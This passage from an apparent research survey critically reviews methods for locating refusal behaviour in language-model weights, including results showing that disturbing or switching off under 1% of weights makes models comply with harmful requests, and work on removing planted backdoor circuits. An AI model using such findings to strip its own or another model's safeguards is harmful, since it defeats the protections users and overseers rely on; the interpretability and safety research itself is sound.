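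The figures for both models are the best from a search over many pairs of cutoffs, so they show how small the set can be when the cutoffs are chosen well. Wei and colleagues did not delete an equally small random set for comparison. Their closest test to a control was deleting the weights ranked lowest for safety. The 7B model still refused nearly all plain harmful prompts after losing up to 55% of its weights this way, whereas deleting 10% at random pushed accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably weakened safety. The scores clearly separate weights the model needs from those it doesn't, but this test doesn't show whether they separate weights needed for refusal from those needed for general ability.

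Wei and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained one on each of the 1,024 attention heads in the 7B model. About half of the probes were more than 95% accurate, and the worst reached 78%. Yet removing the heads with the best probes damaged refusal less than removing the weights chosen by set difference, when the model was equally accurate after either removal. Information about harm is available almost everywhere in the model, so finding it in a component is weak evidence that refusal depends on that component.

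### Scoring whole neurons

The control with random components is present in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. They score a whole row or column of a matrix by switching it off and measuring how far the layer's output moves:

neuron score = ‖ output without the neuron − output with it ‖

A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its score passes a threshold on every harmful query in a collection. The method needs no reference answers, because the scores depend only on how the model processes the query.

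Zhao and colleagues switched off about 0.5% of the neurons in three chat models and scored the replies by keywords. They averaged the attack success rate over three sets of harmful prompts, and averaged accuracy over a knowledge test and a mathematics test.

| Model | Attack success: intact | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off | Accuracy: intact | Safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
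| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0 | 21.9 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.6 | 86.5 | 51.4 | 50.3 |

Deleting random neurons made almost no difference, so the effect depends on which neurons are deleted, not how many. The small loss of accuracy is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues did not exclude neurons that matter for utility, and a neuron that responds to every harmful query could easily respond to every other query too. Wei's group found that deleting the top safety weights without excluding utility weights ruined the model. The two groups used different units and different scores, but neither difference obviously explains why their results differ.

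### Expected Safety Impact

SNIP, Wanda and the neuron score all ask what happens when something disappears. Fine-tuning rarely sets a weight to zero. It moves weights by small amounts in either direction, and a score meant to predict its effects should allow for that. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, built their score, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), on this objection. Let S be the average safety of a model's responses to harmful prompts. If each weight changes by a small amount ΔW, then S changes by approximately

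ΔS ≈ sum over all weights of (∂S/∂W × ΔW)

A weight's importance therefore depends on its gradient and on how far it is likely to move. ESI uses the standard deviation σ of the weights as the estimate of that distance:

ESI = | σ × ∂S/∂W |

The other scores correspond to other guesses about ΔW. For example, weights A and B could come from the same matrix, which has a standard deviation of 0.02. Weight A is 0.001 and has a gradient of 5, while weight B is 0.05 and has a gradient of 1. Both inputs have a norm of 10, and for simplicity the gradients of the loss and of the safety score have the same size.

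| Score | Assumed change in the weight | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | drops to zero | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Wanda | drops to zero | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Gradient alone | the same for every weight | 5 | 1 |
| ESI | in proportion to σ | 0.1 | 0.02 |

SNIP and Wanda rank B first, which is correct for deletion because A is already close to zero and removing it would change little. ESI ranks A first, which is correct for small adjustments because a slight change to A would have a large effect.

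Qi and colleagues compute σ from a single copy of the model. Each weight has only one value in that copy, so σ has to be the spread of a group of weights, such as the matrix the weight belongs to. If all the weights in a group share one σ, ESI ranks them by gradient alone, and σ affects only comparisons between groups. σ also predicts only roughly how far training will move a weight. In the reinforcement learning runs that Mukherjee's group examined, most weights moved by less than 0.00001, far less than the typical spread of a matrix. A ranking requires only that σ be proportional to the movement, but Qi and colleagues assume this without measuring it.

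The other new element is S itself. SNIP's loss measures how likely the model is to produce particular refusals, while S measures how safe its own responses are, according to a judge. The calculation has four steps:

1. The model answers harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection.
2. A judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gives the probability that each answer is safe. The average of these probabilities is the estimate of S.
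3. A gradient cannot pass through the choice of a token, which is all or nothing. Qi and colleagues therefore replace each token with a blend of all possible tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities plus some random noise. At a low temperature setting, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the blend stays close to real text. The name of this technique is Gumbel-Softmax.
4. The model and the judge have different vocabularies, so a table of ones and zeros matches the tokens that spell the same text. The gradient then runs back from the judge's verdict through the blended text to every weight in the model.

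Unlike SNIP, ESI averages the gradient over responses before taking the absolute value, so a weight that makes some answers safer and others less safe can score near zero. The method also doesn't need a model that already refuses, because the judge can score any answer. But the judge rates safety, so a harmless reply that never declines the request counts as much as a refusal. The choice of judge seems to matter little. Switching to GPTFuzz, a much smaller classifier, changed Qi and colleagues' results on the test described next by at most 2.7 percentage points in any of seven models when 1% of the weights were disturbed.

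### Adding noise to the highest-scoring weights

To test the scores, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top-ranked weights and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests. The requests came from HarmBench, a different collection from the one used to compute the scores. GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent after noise was added to 1% of the weights. "Best older score" is the highest result among SNIP, Wanda, the gradient alone and Zhao's neuron score.

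| Model | No noise | Random weights | Best older score | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.3 | 15.6 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.2 | 16.9 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 13.0 | 13.4 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 19.5 | 20.1 | 31.8 | 45.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (mixture) | 20.1 | 21.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture) | 3.2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 24.2 |
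| Qwen3-235B-A22B (mixture) | 9.1 | 9.4 | 15.4 | 33.1 |

The last three are mixture-of-experts models. Each of their layers contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Both Qwen3 mixtures kept more of their safety than the dense models (those without experts), but the scores ranked in the same order everywhere. On WildJailbreak, the same noise raised the rate for Llama-3-8B from 30.5 to 67.5 with ESI, to 50.5 with SNIP, and to 31.6 with random weights.

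The results are strong evidence that sensitivity is concentrated in very few weights. For Llama-3-8B, noise on the top 0.1% by ESI raised the HarmBench rate to 42.4, and going from 1% to 5% added only 2.9 points. Noise on randomly chosen weights had almost no effect. The strict grading also counts against incoherence as the explanation, because an incoherent model would not earn a 5.

The comparison between scores is less fair. SNIP and Wanda predict the effect of deleting weights, but the test adds noise to the weights, which is closer to what ESI assumes. The baselines also used the plain ranking, without the set difference that Wei's group had found essential. The test did not measure accuracy on ordinary tasks after adding the noise, so it does not show whether ESI finds weights that affect safety in particular or weights that the model is sensitive to in general.

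The formula for ΔS also doesn't explain the test results. Random noise is as likely to raise a weight as to lower it, so by the formula its effects on S should cancel on average, and noise should make a model safer about as often as less safe. All seven models became less safe. The damage must come from effects that the formula omits, such as the curvature of S, which makes a change in either direction harmful. Weights with steep gradients often have strong curvature too, which would explain why the ranking works even though the argument for it doesn't cover random noise.

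The test also favours the judge over the older losses when Qi and colleagues run it on Qwen2.5-14B before any instruction or safety training. At that stage, the model complied with 55.1% of the harmful requests. Adding noise to the top 1% of weights by ESI raised this to 78.5%, while using the older scores to choose the weights never raised it above 56.0%. A score that relies on the model's refusals is less informative when the model has never learned to refuse. Qi and colleagues also test the ESI ranking separately by using it to select weights for training and for freezing.

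### Where the weights lie

So far, different methods have not found the same location for refusal in the model, although they should if it had a definite one. The layer numbers in the table start from 0, and most of the models have 28 or 32 layers.

| Study | What could be selected | Where the important parts were |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | the same share of every row in all seven matrices | less overlap with utility in MLPs than in attention |
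| Zhao and colleagues | rows and columns in attention and MLPs | mostly attention, in the first 10 to 16 layers |
| Qi and colleagues | any weight | value matrices and MLPs in middle layers; late experts in mixture models |
| Zong and colleagues | whole groups of matrices | MLPs, especially layers 8–11 |
| Kasliwal and colleagues | output channels of MLPs, except in the first layer | layers 1–6 and the last layer |

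The fourth row comes from an experiment in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, August 2026), which used two pairs of models. The models in each pair have the same architecture, but one had been through safety training that the other had not. The researchers copied selected matrices from the safety-trained model into its partner and checked whether the partner began to refuse. They kept only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner originally answered, up to 30 from each benchmark, and read all the replies themselves. Unlike deleting weights, copying them tests whether they are enough to produce refusal in another model.

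| Copied weights | Qwen-based pair: refusals out of 30 | Llama-based pair: refusals out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP matrices | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |

On the benchmarks TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, copying the MLPs brought over at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention matrices, and Zong and colleagues conclude that MLP weights dominate. But the MLPs also hold 4.2 times as many weights as the attention matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, and about 6.9 times as many in the Qwen-based pair. In a larger check on the Qwen-based pair with 100 prompts, the MLP transplant produced 61 refusals and the attention transplant 8. That ratio of 7.6 is close to the 6.9 or so expected if refusal were spread evenly over all the weights.

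Such a ratio is only a rough guide, because the effects of the two transplants don't sum to the full effect of safety training. The safety-trained model had refused all 100 prompts, but the two transplants together account for at most 69. For the other 31 or more, neither the MLPs nor the attention matrices were enough alone. Transplanting the MLPs also caused more over-refusal than transplanting attention, with 33 refusals compared with 2 on 100 harmless prompts selected in a similar way.

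To find the depth, Zong and colleagues copied MLPs in blocks of four layers, at each step adding the block that gained the most refusals. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, one for each combination of model pair and benchmark, but this result is less decisive than it sounds. In the Llama-based pair, no single block produced more than 2 refusals out of 30. On SGXSTest, no block in that pair produced any, so a tie-breaking rule that counted other safe answers decided the choice. In the Qwen-based pair, five of the seven blocks tied on SGXSTest with 3 refusals each.

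In the 100-prompt check, layers 8–11 led with 13 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20–23, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Copying attention and MLPs together from the second half of the network transferred 44 refusals, compared with 24 from the first half, which contains layers 8–11. The Llama-based pair showed the reverse on two benchmarks, where the first half transferred 18 and 10 refusals and the second half transferred none. There is good evidence that a block in the middle can contribute to refusal, but little evidence that refusal is concentrated there.

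A block's value also seems to depend on which others are already in place, so a ranking of single blocks can't show which combination would work best. In the 100-prompt check, the count rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with the last block. In the Llama-based pair, adding a seventh block cut refusals on SGXSTest from 8 to 4. These numbers are small, and the models sampled their replies with some randomness, but five of the six searches had at least one such drop.

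Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, found almost the opposite pattern in the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the model twice on each harmful prompt, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant answer. They then estimated how much each component contributed to the difference between the two runs' next-token predictions, using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages gradients along a path from one run to the other. The top 20% of channels were mostly in layers 1–6 and layer 31, with few in between.

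Kasliwal and colleagues scored only the output channels of MLPs (4,096 in each of 31 layers, or 126,976 in total), so attention could not appear in this result. They chose these channels because attribution was strongest there and because each one corresponds neatly to a set of weights. The depth pattern within the MLPs is a real finding, but the set-up may have contributed to it. The two runs differ only in the words of the added opening. Early layers process those words and the last layer turns the result into a prediction, so these layers would respond strongly even if other layers determined whether the model refused.

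Zhao and colleagues' finding that safety neurons are mostly in attention also depends on how they measured importance. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 77% of their safety neurons were in attention, although attention has fewer than half as many weights as the MLPs. The fast version of their score measures a change in the layer's output for MLPs, but a change in how strongly tokens draw on one another for attention. These quantities have different scales, so the thresholds largely determine how many neurons come from each. When Qi and colleagues reproduced the method for comparison, they set the number of neurons from each by hand. The attention formula also contains only the query and key matrices, so it cannot be used to measure the importance of the value matrices that stand out under ESI.

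The finding about depth is better supported, because Zhao and colleagues tested it by switching off safety neurons. Switching off those in the first 10 layers was enough to break safety almost completely in Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, and the first 16 layers were enough in Llama-3-8B. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, safety broke down only after they had switched off nearly all the safety neurons.

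Wei and colleagues selected the same percentage of weights from every row of every matrix, so their rule largely determined where the selected weights were. Layers could differ in the share they contributed only after the weights that also mattered for utility were subtracted. This overlap with utility was lower in MLPs, which shows that refusal is easiest to separate from other abilities there, but not necessarily that most of it takes place there.

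ESI comes closest to an open search because it ranks all the weights together. Qi and colleagues add up the scores within each layer or type of matrix, which favours large matrices. The value matrices still score highly, although in Llama-3-8B each has only a fourteenth as many weights as an MLP matrix. But this model also shares each value head among four query heads, so changing a value weight affects four heads at once. That would raise the weight's gradient for any behaviour, and ESI does not subtract a weight's importance to utility from its score. Size also matters in the mixture-of-experts models. Experts hold roughly 95% of the weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so even a random selection of weights would come mostly from experts. Size does not explain why the late experts score higher than the early ones.

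*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) maps safety neurons for image and text inputs in models that read both. It notes that the search with images covered four types of component, while the search with text covered only three. The text search left out MLP outputs, so they can appear only on the image map.

Several of the locations could still be correct at once. A model has to read a request, recognise it as harmful and write a refusal, probably at different depths. Breaking any of these steps would stop the refusal, so deletion can reveal necessary weights in early layers while a transplant reveals useful ones in later layers. To test whether the locations differ for this reason or because of the methods, researchers would have to compute the scores for every matrix of one model, subtract utility in the same way each time, and then delete or transplant equal numbers of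 weights from each location.

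## Whether refusal depends on one set of weights or many

The searches may find refusal in different places partly because importance scores rate each weight separately, although weights produce a refusal together. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) learn the whole mask by gradient descent instead of using scores. They can also rerun the search from scratch on the same model and check whether it produces the same mask.

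### Learning a mask

Yu and colleagues select from MLP neurons, each of which is one row of a gate, up or down matrix. Llama-3-8B has 32,768 such neurons per layer and about 1.05 million overall. The search changes only the mask and keeps the weights fixed. At every step, the mask defines two partial models, the refusal circuit with only the selected neurons and the complement with the rest. Both keep all the attention blocks intact.

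Each harmful prompt in the training data comes with a refusal and a compliant answer. The loss has three terms:

loss = α × (circuit's loss on the refusals) + β × (complement's loss on the compliant answers) + λ × (size of the mask)

The first term falls as the circuit gets better at refusing. The second falls as the complement becomes less likely to refuse, which moves the neurons needed for refusal out of the complement and into the circuit. This term also rules out the trivial solution of selecting every neuron, since a complement without any MLP neurons could not produce a fluent answer. The last term keeps the mask small by removing neurons the circuit doesn't need.

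Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones directly, because it relies on how the loss responds to tiny changes, and a mask entry can only jump between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues therefore use a technique called the straight-through estimator. They give each neuron a hidden value between 0 and 1 and switch the neuron on if that value is above 0.5. The model runs using only the on-off settings, but the program computes the gradient as if each setting were its hidden value, then updates the hidden value.

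Suppose a neuron's hidden value is 0.55 and each update lowers it by 0.02. After two updates the value is 0.51, the neuron is still on, and the model's output has not changed. The third update takes it to 0.49 and switches the neuron off. The hidden value accumulates small changes, as the 32-bit master copy does in bfloat16 training.

A simpler approach would multiply each neuron's output by its hidden value, but the circuit could then come to depend on neurons running at 30% strength, and rounding the values to 0 or 1 at the end would change how it behaves. In *SafeSeek*, an earlier paper with the same first author, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) left out the estimator when removing the neurons behind a backdoor, a planted behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. The backdoor stopped working, but accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K was zero, compared with 72.0% with the estimator.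 Accuracy on MMLU was 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

SafeEvo may bring back a little of this mismatch. Yu and colleagues built the circuits they switched off in later tests from a fixed number of neurons with the highest hidden values, instead of all those above 0.5. The lowest value among them was about 0.62, so these circuits may be smaller than the masks used during training.

### What the learned circuits do

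The researchers tested the circuits on harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset they had not used in the search. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but have not had separate safety training. The researchers call the third model the base version of Mistral-7B in the main results but the instruction-tuned version in the appendix.

| Model | Whole model refuses | Circuit refuses | Complement refuses | Density of the mask |
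|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.04% | 100% | 0% | 0.74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.15% | 100% | 0% | 0.80% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.63% | 100% | 0% | 0.75% |

According to the appendix, this test used 50 prompts, so a circuit that refused all of them could still have a true refusal rate as low as about 93%. The appendix also lists 10,376 neurons for the Llama circuit, which is 0.99% of the MLP rows, so the density figure of 0.74% must have a different base or describe a different mask.

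Much more than 0.74% of the model is running when the circuit produces a refusal. In Llama-3-8B, the attention blocks and the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back hold about 30% of the weights, and the mask leaves all of them on. The result shows that very few MLP neurons are enough for refusal when all the non-MLP weights stay on.

Oddly, the circuits also refuse far more often than the models they come from. The Mistral circuit refuses every prompt, while the full model refuses about 16% of them, so the circuit is not a smaller copy of the model. The neurons outside the circuit may normally suppress refusal, or the search may have created a behaviour that the model did not have in this form. There are enormously many ways to choose 10,000 neurons from a million, and fitting that choice to examples of refusals is a kind of training, even though no weights change. Learning masks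 for a behaviour that the model never shows, such as answering every question with a recipe, could separate the two explanations. If that worked equally well, a successful mask would be weak evidence of what the model had already learned.

Switching the circuit off gives better evidence that the model itself uses these neurons. Yu and colleagues did this on 159 HarmBench prompts and compared the results with those from switching off the same number of random neurons in each matrix. A phrase-based classifier counted refusals, and Llama-Guard-3-8B classified responses as safe or unsafe.

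| Model | Refusals: intact | Circuit off | Random neurons off | Unsafe: intact | Circuit off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

Damage to fluency is unlikely to explain the loss of refusals, because Llama-Guard would rarely rate incoherent text as unsafe. The random-neuron control shows that the choice of neurons matters for Llama and Mistral. The evidence is less clear for Qwen, where the random mask raised unsafe responses by 31 points, compared with 56 for the selected neurons. Each model had only one random mask, so there is no way to tell whether Qwen's was unusual.

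### Refusing everything

A safety mechanism has to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. SafeEvo's loss does not require it to answer harmless ones, because every prompt in the search is harmful. A circuit that refused every request would do very well on the loss and score 100% in the test above.

Yu and colleagues did not test the isolated circuits on harmless prompts, so it is unknown whether the circuits distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones. They ran XSTest only on complete models, which do make this distinction. Before any further training, Llama-3-8B refused 0.8% of XSTest's safe prompts and Qwen2.5-7B refused 5.2%.

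SafeSeek includes a comparable test for backdoors, one of which made the model refuse whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The isolated backdoor circuit refused all prompts with the trigger and almost none without it, but its training loss had included both kinds of prompt. SafeSeek used only harmful prompts to find and test its safety circuits. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit with 0.32% of the attention heads and 1.38% of the neurons had an attack success rate of zero, as judged by Llama-Guard. This is weaker evidence than SafeEvo's count of explicit refusals, because a circuit that produced nonsense would also have an attack success rate near zero.

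*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports that adding a single direction to the activations of Qwen2.5 3B raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 1.8% to 99.5%. For the 7B model, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.8%. Adding this direction is enough to produce refusals, but a model that relied on it alone would be useless because it would refuse harmless requests too.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) gives a reason to suspect something similar in a mask made only of MLP neurons. It measures how closely each component's output points along the refusal direction. The MLPs pushed towards refusal by similar amounts on harmful and harmless prompts. Several attention heads pushed towards refusal on harmful prompts and had no effect, or the opposite effect, on harmless ones. If this pattern holds in the models that Yu and colleagues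 studied, the neurons in the circuit supply a constant push towards refusal and the attention heads determine when the model refuses.

SafeEvo's circuits keep all their attention heads, so they might still distinguish the two kinds of prompt. But attention heads in later layers process the output of earlier MLPs, and about 99% of the MLP neurons are off. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness appearing first, at the last token of the instruction. A mask could therefore keep the part that produces refusals and remove the part that recognises harm, and a test on harmful prompts would not detect the loss.

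### Repeating the search

Yu and colleagues also ran several independent searches on the same version of Llama-3-8B. The circuits they found had an average overlap of 0.26, measured as intersection over union (IoU), which is also known as Jaccard similarity:

IoU = (neurons in both masks) / (neurons in at least one mask)

This number is easy to misread. If two masks of equal size have an overlap of J, the share of each mask that also appears in the other is

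share = 2J / (1 + J)

An overlap of 0.3 means that two masks share 46% of their members. For example, two masks of 100 neurons that share 46 cover 154 in total, and 46/154 is about 0.3. SafeEvo's overlap of 0.26 corresponds to 41%. Two random masks that each select 1% of the neurons would share only about 1% of their members, which is an overlap of about 0.005.

Separate searches find circuits that are clearly related but mostly different, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly. But when they switched off one circuit, Llama-3-8B refused none of the 159 prompts. That makes refusal hard to call redundant in the usual sense, because no other circuit took over when the first was disabled.

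The two results are compatible if every circuit needs the same core. Suppose each circuit has 100 neurons, with 40 common to all circuits and 60 drawn from a large pool of interchangeable ones. Two circuits would then have an overlap of about 0.25 (40 shared neurons out of 160 distinct ones), close to the measured value. Each circuit would be enough to produce refusals, and deleting either would stop them because it would remove the core. Testing the shared neurons on their own, and then switching off only those neurons, would show whether such a core exists.

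The definition of a neuron could also make the overlap look too low. The MLP multiplies the gate and up results entry by entry, so switching off a unit's row in either matrix sets its product to zero. Two searches can therefore disable the same unit by selecting different rows, which the overlap measure counts as different neurons.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on refusals and repeated the search at successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) to see how the circuit changes during safety training. Each search started from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between circuits from consecutive checkpoints was 0.98 at first and fell to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. The overlap between the original circuit and those from several checkpoints later was about 0.60, which means they shared 75% of their neurons.

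These numbers are much higher than 0.26, but mainly because a search that starts from an old circuit tends to end near it. They show that a valid circuit remains close to the old one during training. They are weaker evidence of how much training changed the mechanism, because the mask might drift even if the model stayed the same. Restarting the search from an existing circuit without training the model in between would measure that drift. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changing circuits may explain why safety training harms other abilities, since the updates can also change weights that serve those abilities. To test this, they confined later training to the original circuit.

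### Ten datasets, four methods

Other searches might disagree less than SafeEvo's, since methods such as SNIP and Wanda give the same scores each time they are run on the same data, but those scores can still change with the data. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They argue that if a model has a true safety region, any reasonable collection of harmful prompts should lead to it.

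The researchers applied four published methods to ten datasets each. The methods were SNIP and Wanda, which they counted as one; Zhao's neuron score; NLSR, which selects entries of the two thin LoRA matrices; and SafeLayer, which looks for a block of consecutive layers. For each method, one dataset came from the original work, and they sampled the other nine, at the same size, from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of questions and answers about harmful topics. The table gives the overlap of all ten masks for each method, before and after using set difference to remove the weights that matter for ordinary answers.

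| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap without utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Zhao's score | neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA entries | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | LoRA entries | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| SafeLayer | layers | no consistent result | no consistent result |

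Li and colleagues describe these overlaps as low to moderate and conclude that the methods do not find a stable region that is independent of the data. But their measure is much stricter than the one for two masks. It divides the number of weights in all ten masks by the number in at least one, so a weight that appears in some masks but not all ten adds only to the denominator.

If ten masks of 100 weights each have 60 weights in common, and the other 40 in each mask appear in no other mask, then any two masks have an overlap (shared weights divided by total distinct weights) of 60/140, or 0.43. The overlap of all ten is 60/460, or 0.13, even though 60% of every mask is the same.

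The lowest SNIP overlap for Llama-2-7B-chat was 0.29, with masks that select 1% of the weights. The share of each mask common to all ten could be anywhere from 31%, if every other selected weight appeared in nine masks, to 80%, if every other selected weight appeared in only one. Ten random masks of this size would have an expected overlap of about 10⁻¹⁹, so the observed overlap is not due to chance, although the masks are not identical.

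Many of the weights that the safety masks share are not specific to safety. When Li and colleagues used set difference to remove the top 2% of utility weights from the SNIP masks, the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18. A weight that is important for nearly all text will be in every safety mask, so it raises the overlap unless it is removed. For example, two masks of ten weights that share five general-purpose weights and two safety weights have an overlap of 7/13, or 0.54. Removing the general-purpose weights leaves five weights in each mask, two of them shared, and the overlap falls to 2/8, or 0.25.

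This also explains why Wanda looks more stable than SNIP. Wanda favours large weights whose inputs are large on almost any text, so it can give consistent results by repeatedly selecting weights that matter for all tasks. With 1% of the weights selected, Wanda's overlap in Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 0.57 to 0.31 when an equally large set of utility weights was removed.

### How the choice of data affects the mask

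Li and colleagues tested whether the overlap would settle at a stable value as they added datasets. For Zhao's method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the result depended on the order in which they added them. When they started with the original dataset and added the nine new ones, the last addition lowered the overlap without utility weights by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order and added the original dataset last, that addition lowered it by 23.7%. The nine new datasets came from one source and were nearly identical in meaning, so the apparent convergence in the first order showed only that similar data gives similar masks.

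They then built datasets that each covered one type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar prompts produced more similar masks, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. Five types of harm gave only ten pairs to compare, and the correlations for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat were not statistically significant. For Zhao's method, with twelve types, the correlations were weak, at 0.12 to 0.28.

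If refusals of drug requests and of cybercrime requests depend partly on different weights, both masks could be correct but incomplete. An ideal method would find different weights for different kinds of harm, so requiring every dataset to lead to the same region would be too strict. But the variation could also be noise in the scores. It would help to measure the overlap of ten masks for an ordinary ability, such as mathematics, each computed from a different set of problems. Li and colleagues used a single utility dataset, so there is no such figure to compare with 0.29.

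The result for NLSR on Mistral may have less to do with safety than with LoRA itself. Many pairs of thin matrices B and A give the same update BA, because a change to A's rows can undo any invertible mixing of B's columns. Two training runs could therefore change the model in nearly the same way, yet produce matrices whose largest entries are in different places. Comparing the products BA would avoid this problem.

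Li and colleagues tried to replicate SafeLayer but failed at the second of its two steps. The first step compares a model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts, layer by layer. They reproduced this step in four models, and with all ten datasets the vectors for the two kinds of prompt began to separate in the middle layers. The second step is meant to find the exact boundaries of the safety layers by strengthening or weakening blocks of layers and counting how many harmless prompts the model then refuses. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so they used both phrase matching and GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed closely with a human reader, but neither method reproduced the published refusal counts for Llama-2.

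The boundary also moved when the prompts changed. Depending on the dataset, over-refusal in Llama-2 peaked when the block ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29. For Llama-3 the peaks were at layers 13, 16 and 28. These models do seem to come to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in their middle layers, but the experiments don't reliably identify which layers are responsible for refusing.

Li and colleagues assess how consistent the methods are and do not dispute that they work in particular settings. They list several possible explanations for their findings, including a safety region with no sharp boundary and one in which other neurons take over when some are frozen. Overlap cannot distinguish between these explanations because it only compares lists of weights. Two sets with no weights in common could have the same effect, and even a small difference between sets could involve the weights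 that matter most.

### Directions instead of weights

Masks might select different weights because individual weights are the wrong unit for locating refusal. Refusal could depend on a stable set of directions, each involving many weights. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning are based on this idea and try to protect a safety subspace, which is the set of all changes that can be made by combining a few such directions.

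Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a subspace specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which alignment had changed each matrix most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay within those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should matter much more for the harmful update than for the mathematical one.

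The table shows the results of keeping half of the directions. The control keeps an equal number of directions chosen at random from the same alignment update. Accuracy is on GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Accuracy before and after full update | Top half | Random half | Harm before and after full update | Top half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13, 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
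| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47, 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61, 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

In all five models, the top directions preserved more of the effect of both updates than random directions did, even though the two sets of directions contained about the same share of each update's squared Frobenius norm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along the top directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether useful or harmful.

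They also say that the directions strengthen both kinds of behaviour equally, but their numbers support this less well. In Llama-2-7B, the top half preserved 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21% for the random half. For accuracy, the figures were 60% and 50%. The differences in accuracy are only one or two percentage points, close to what chance could produce in a single test of this size, although they all have the same sign. The directions are clearly not exclusive to safety, but in some models they may affect safety more than mathematics.

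In a second, reverse experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay in the top alignment directions. This lowered harmfulness and mathematical accuracy together. It reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. Tests on two of the Qwen models ruled out a general loss of ability or excessive refusal as the explanation, since their MMLU scores stayed the same and they refused only 3–6% of harmless XSTest prompts.

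Finally, they compared the main directions of different updates and found that the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematical one. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update should use the same directions as the alignment update, because one takes safety away and the other adds it. The overlap with mathematics may partly reflect how the updates were made, since the harmful and mathematical updates both began from the same aligned model and used the same training settings. But when the researchers did the safety training themselves, the safety update also overlapped more with the mathematical update than with the harmful one.

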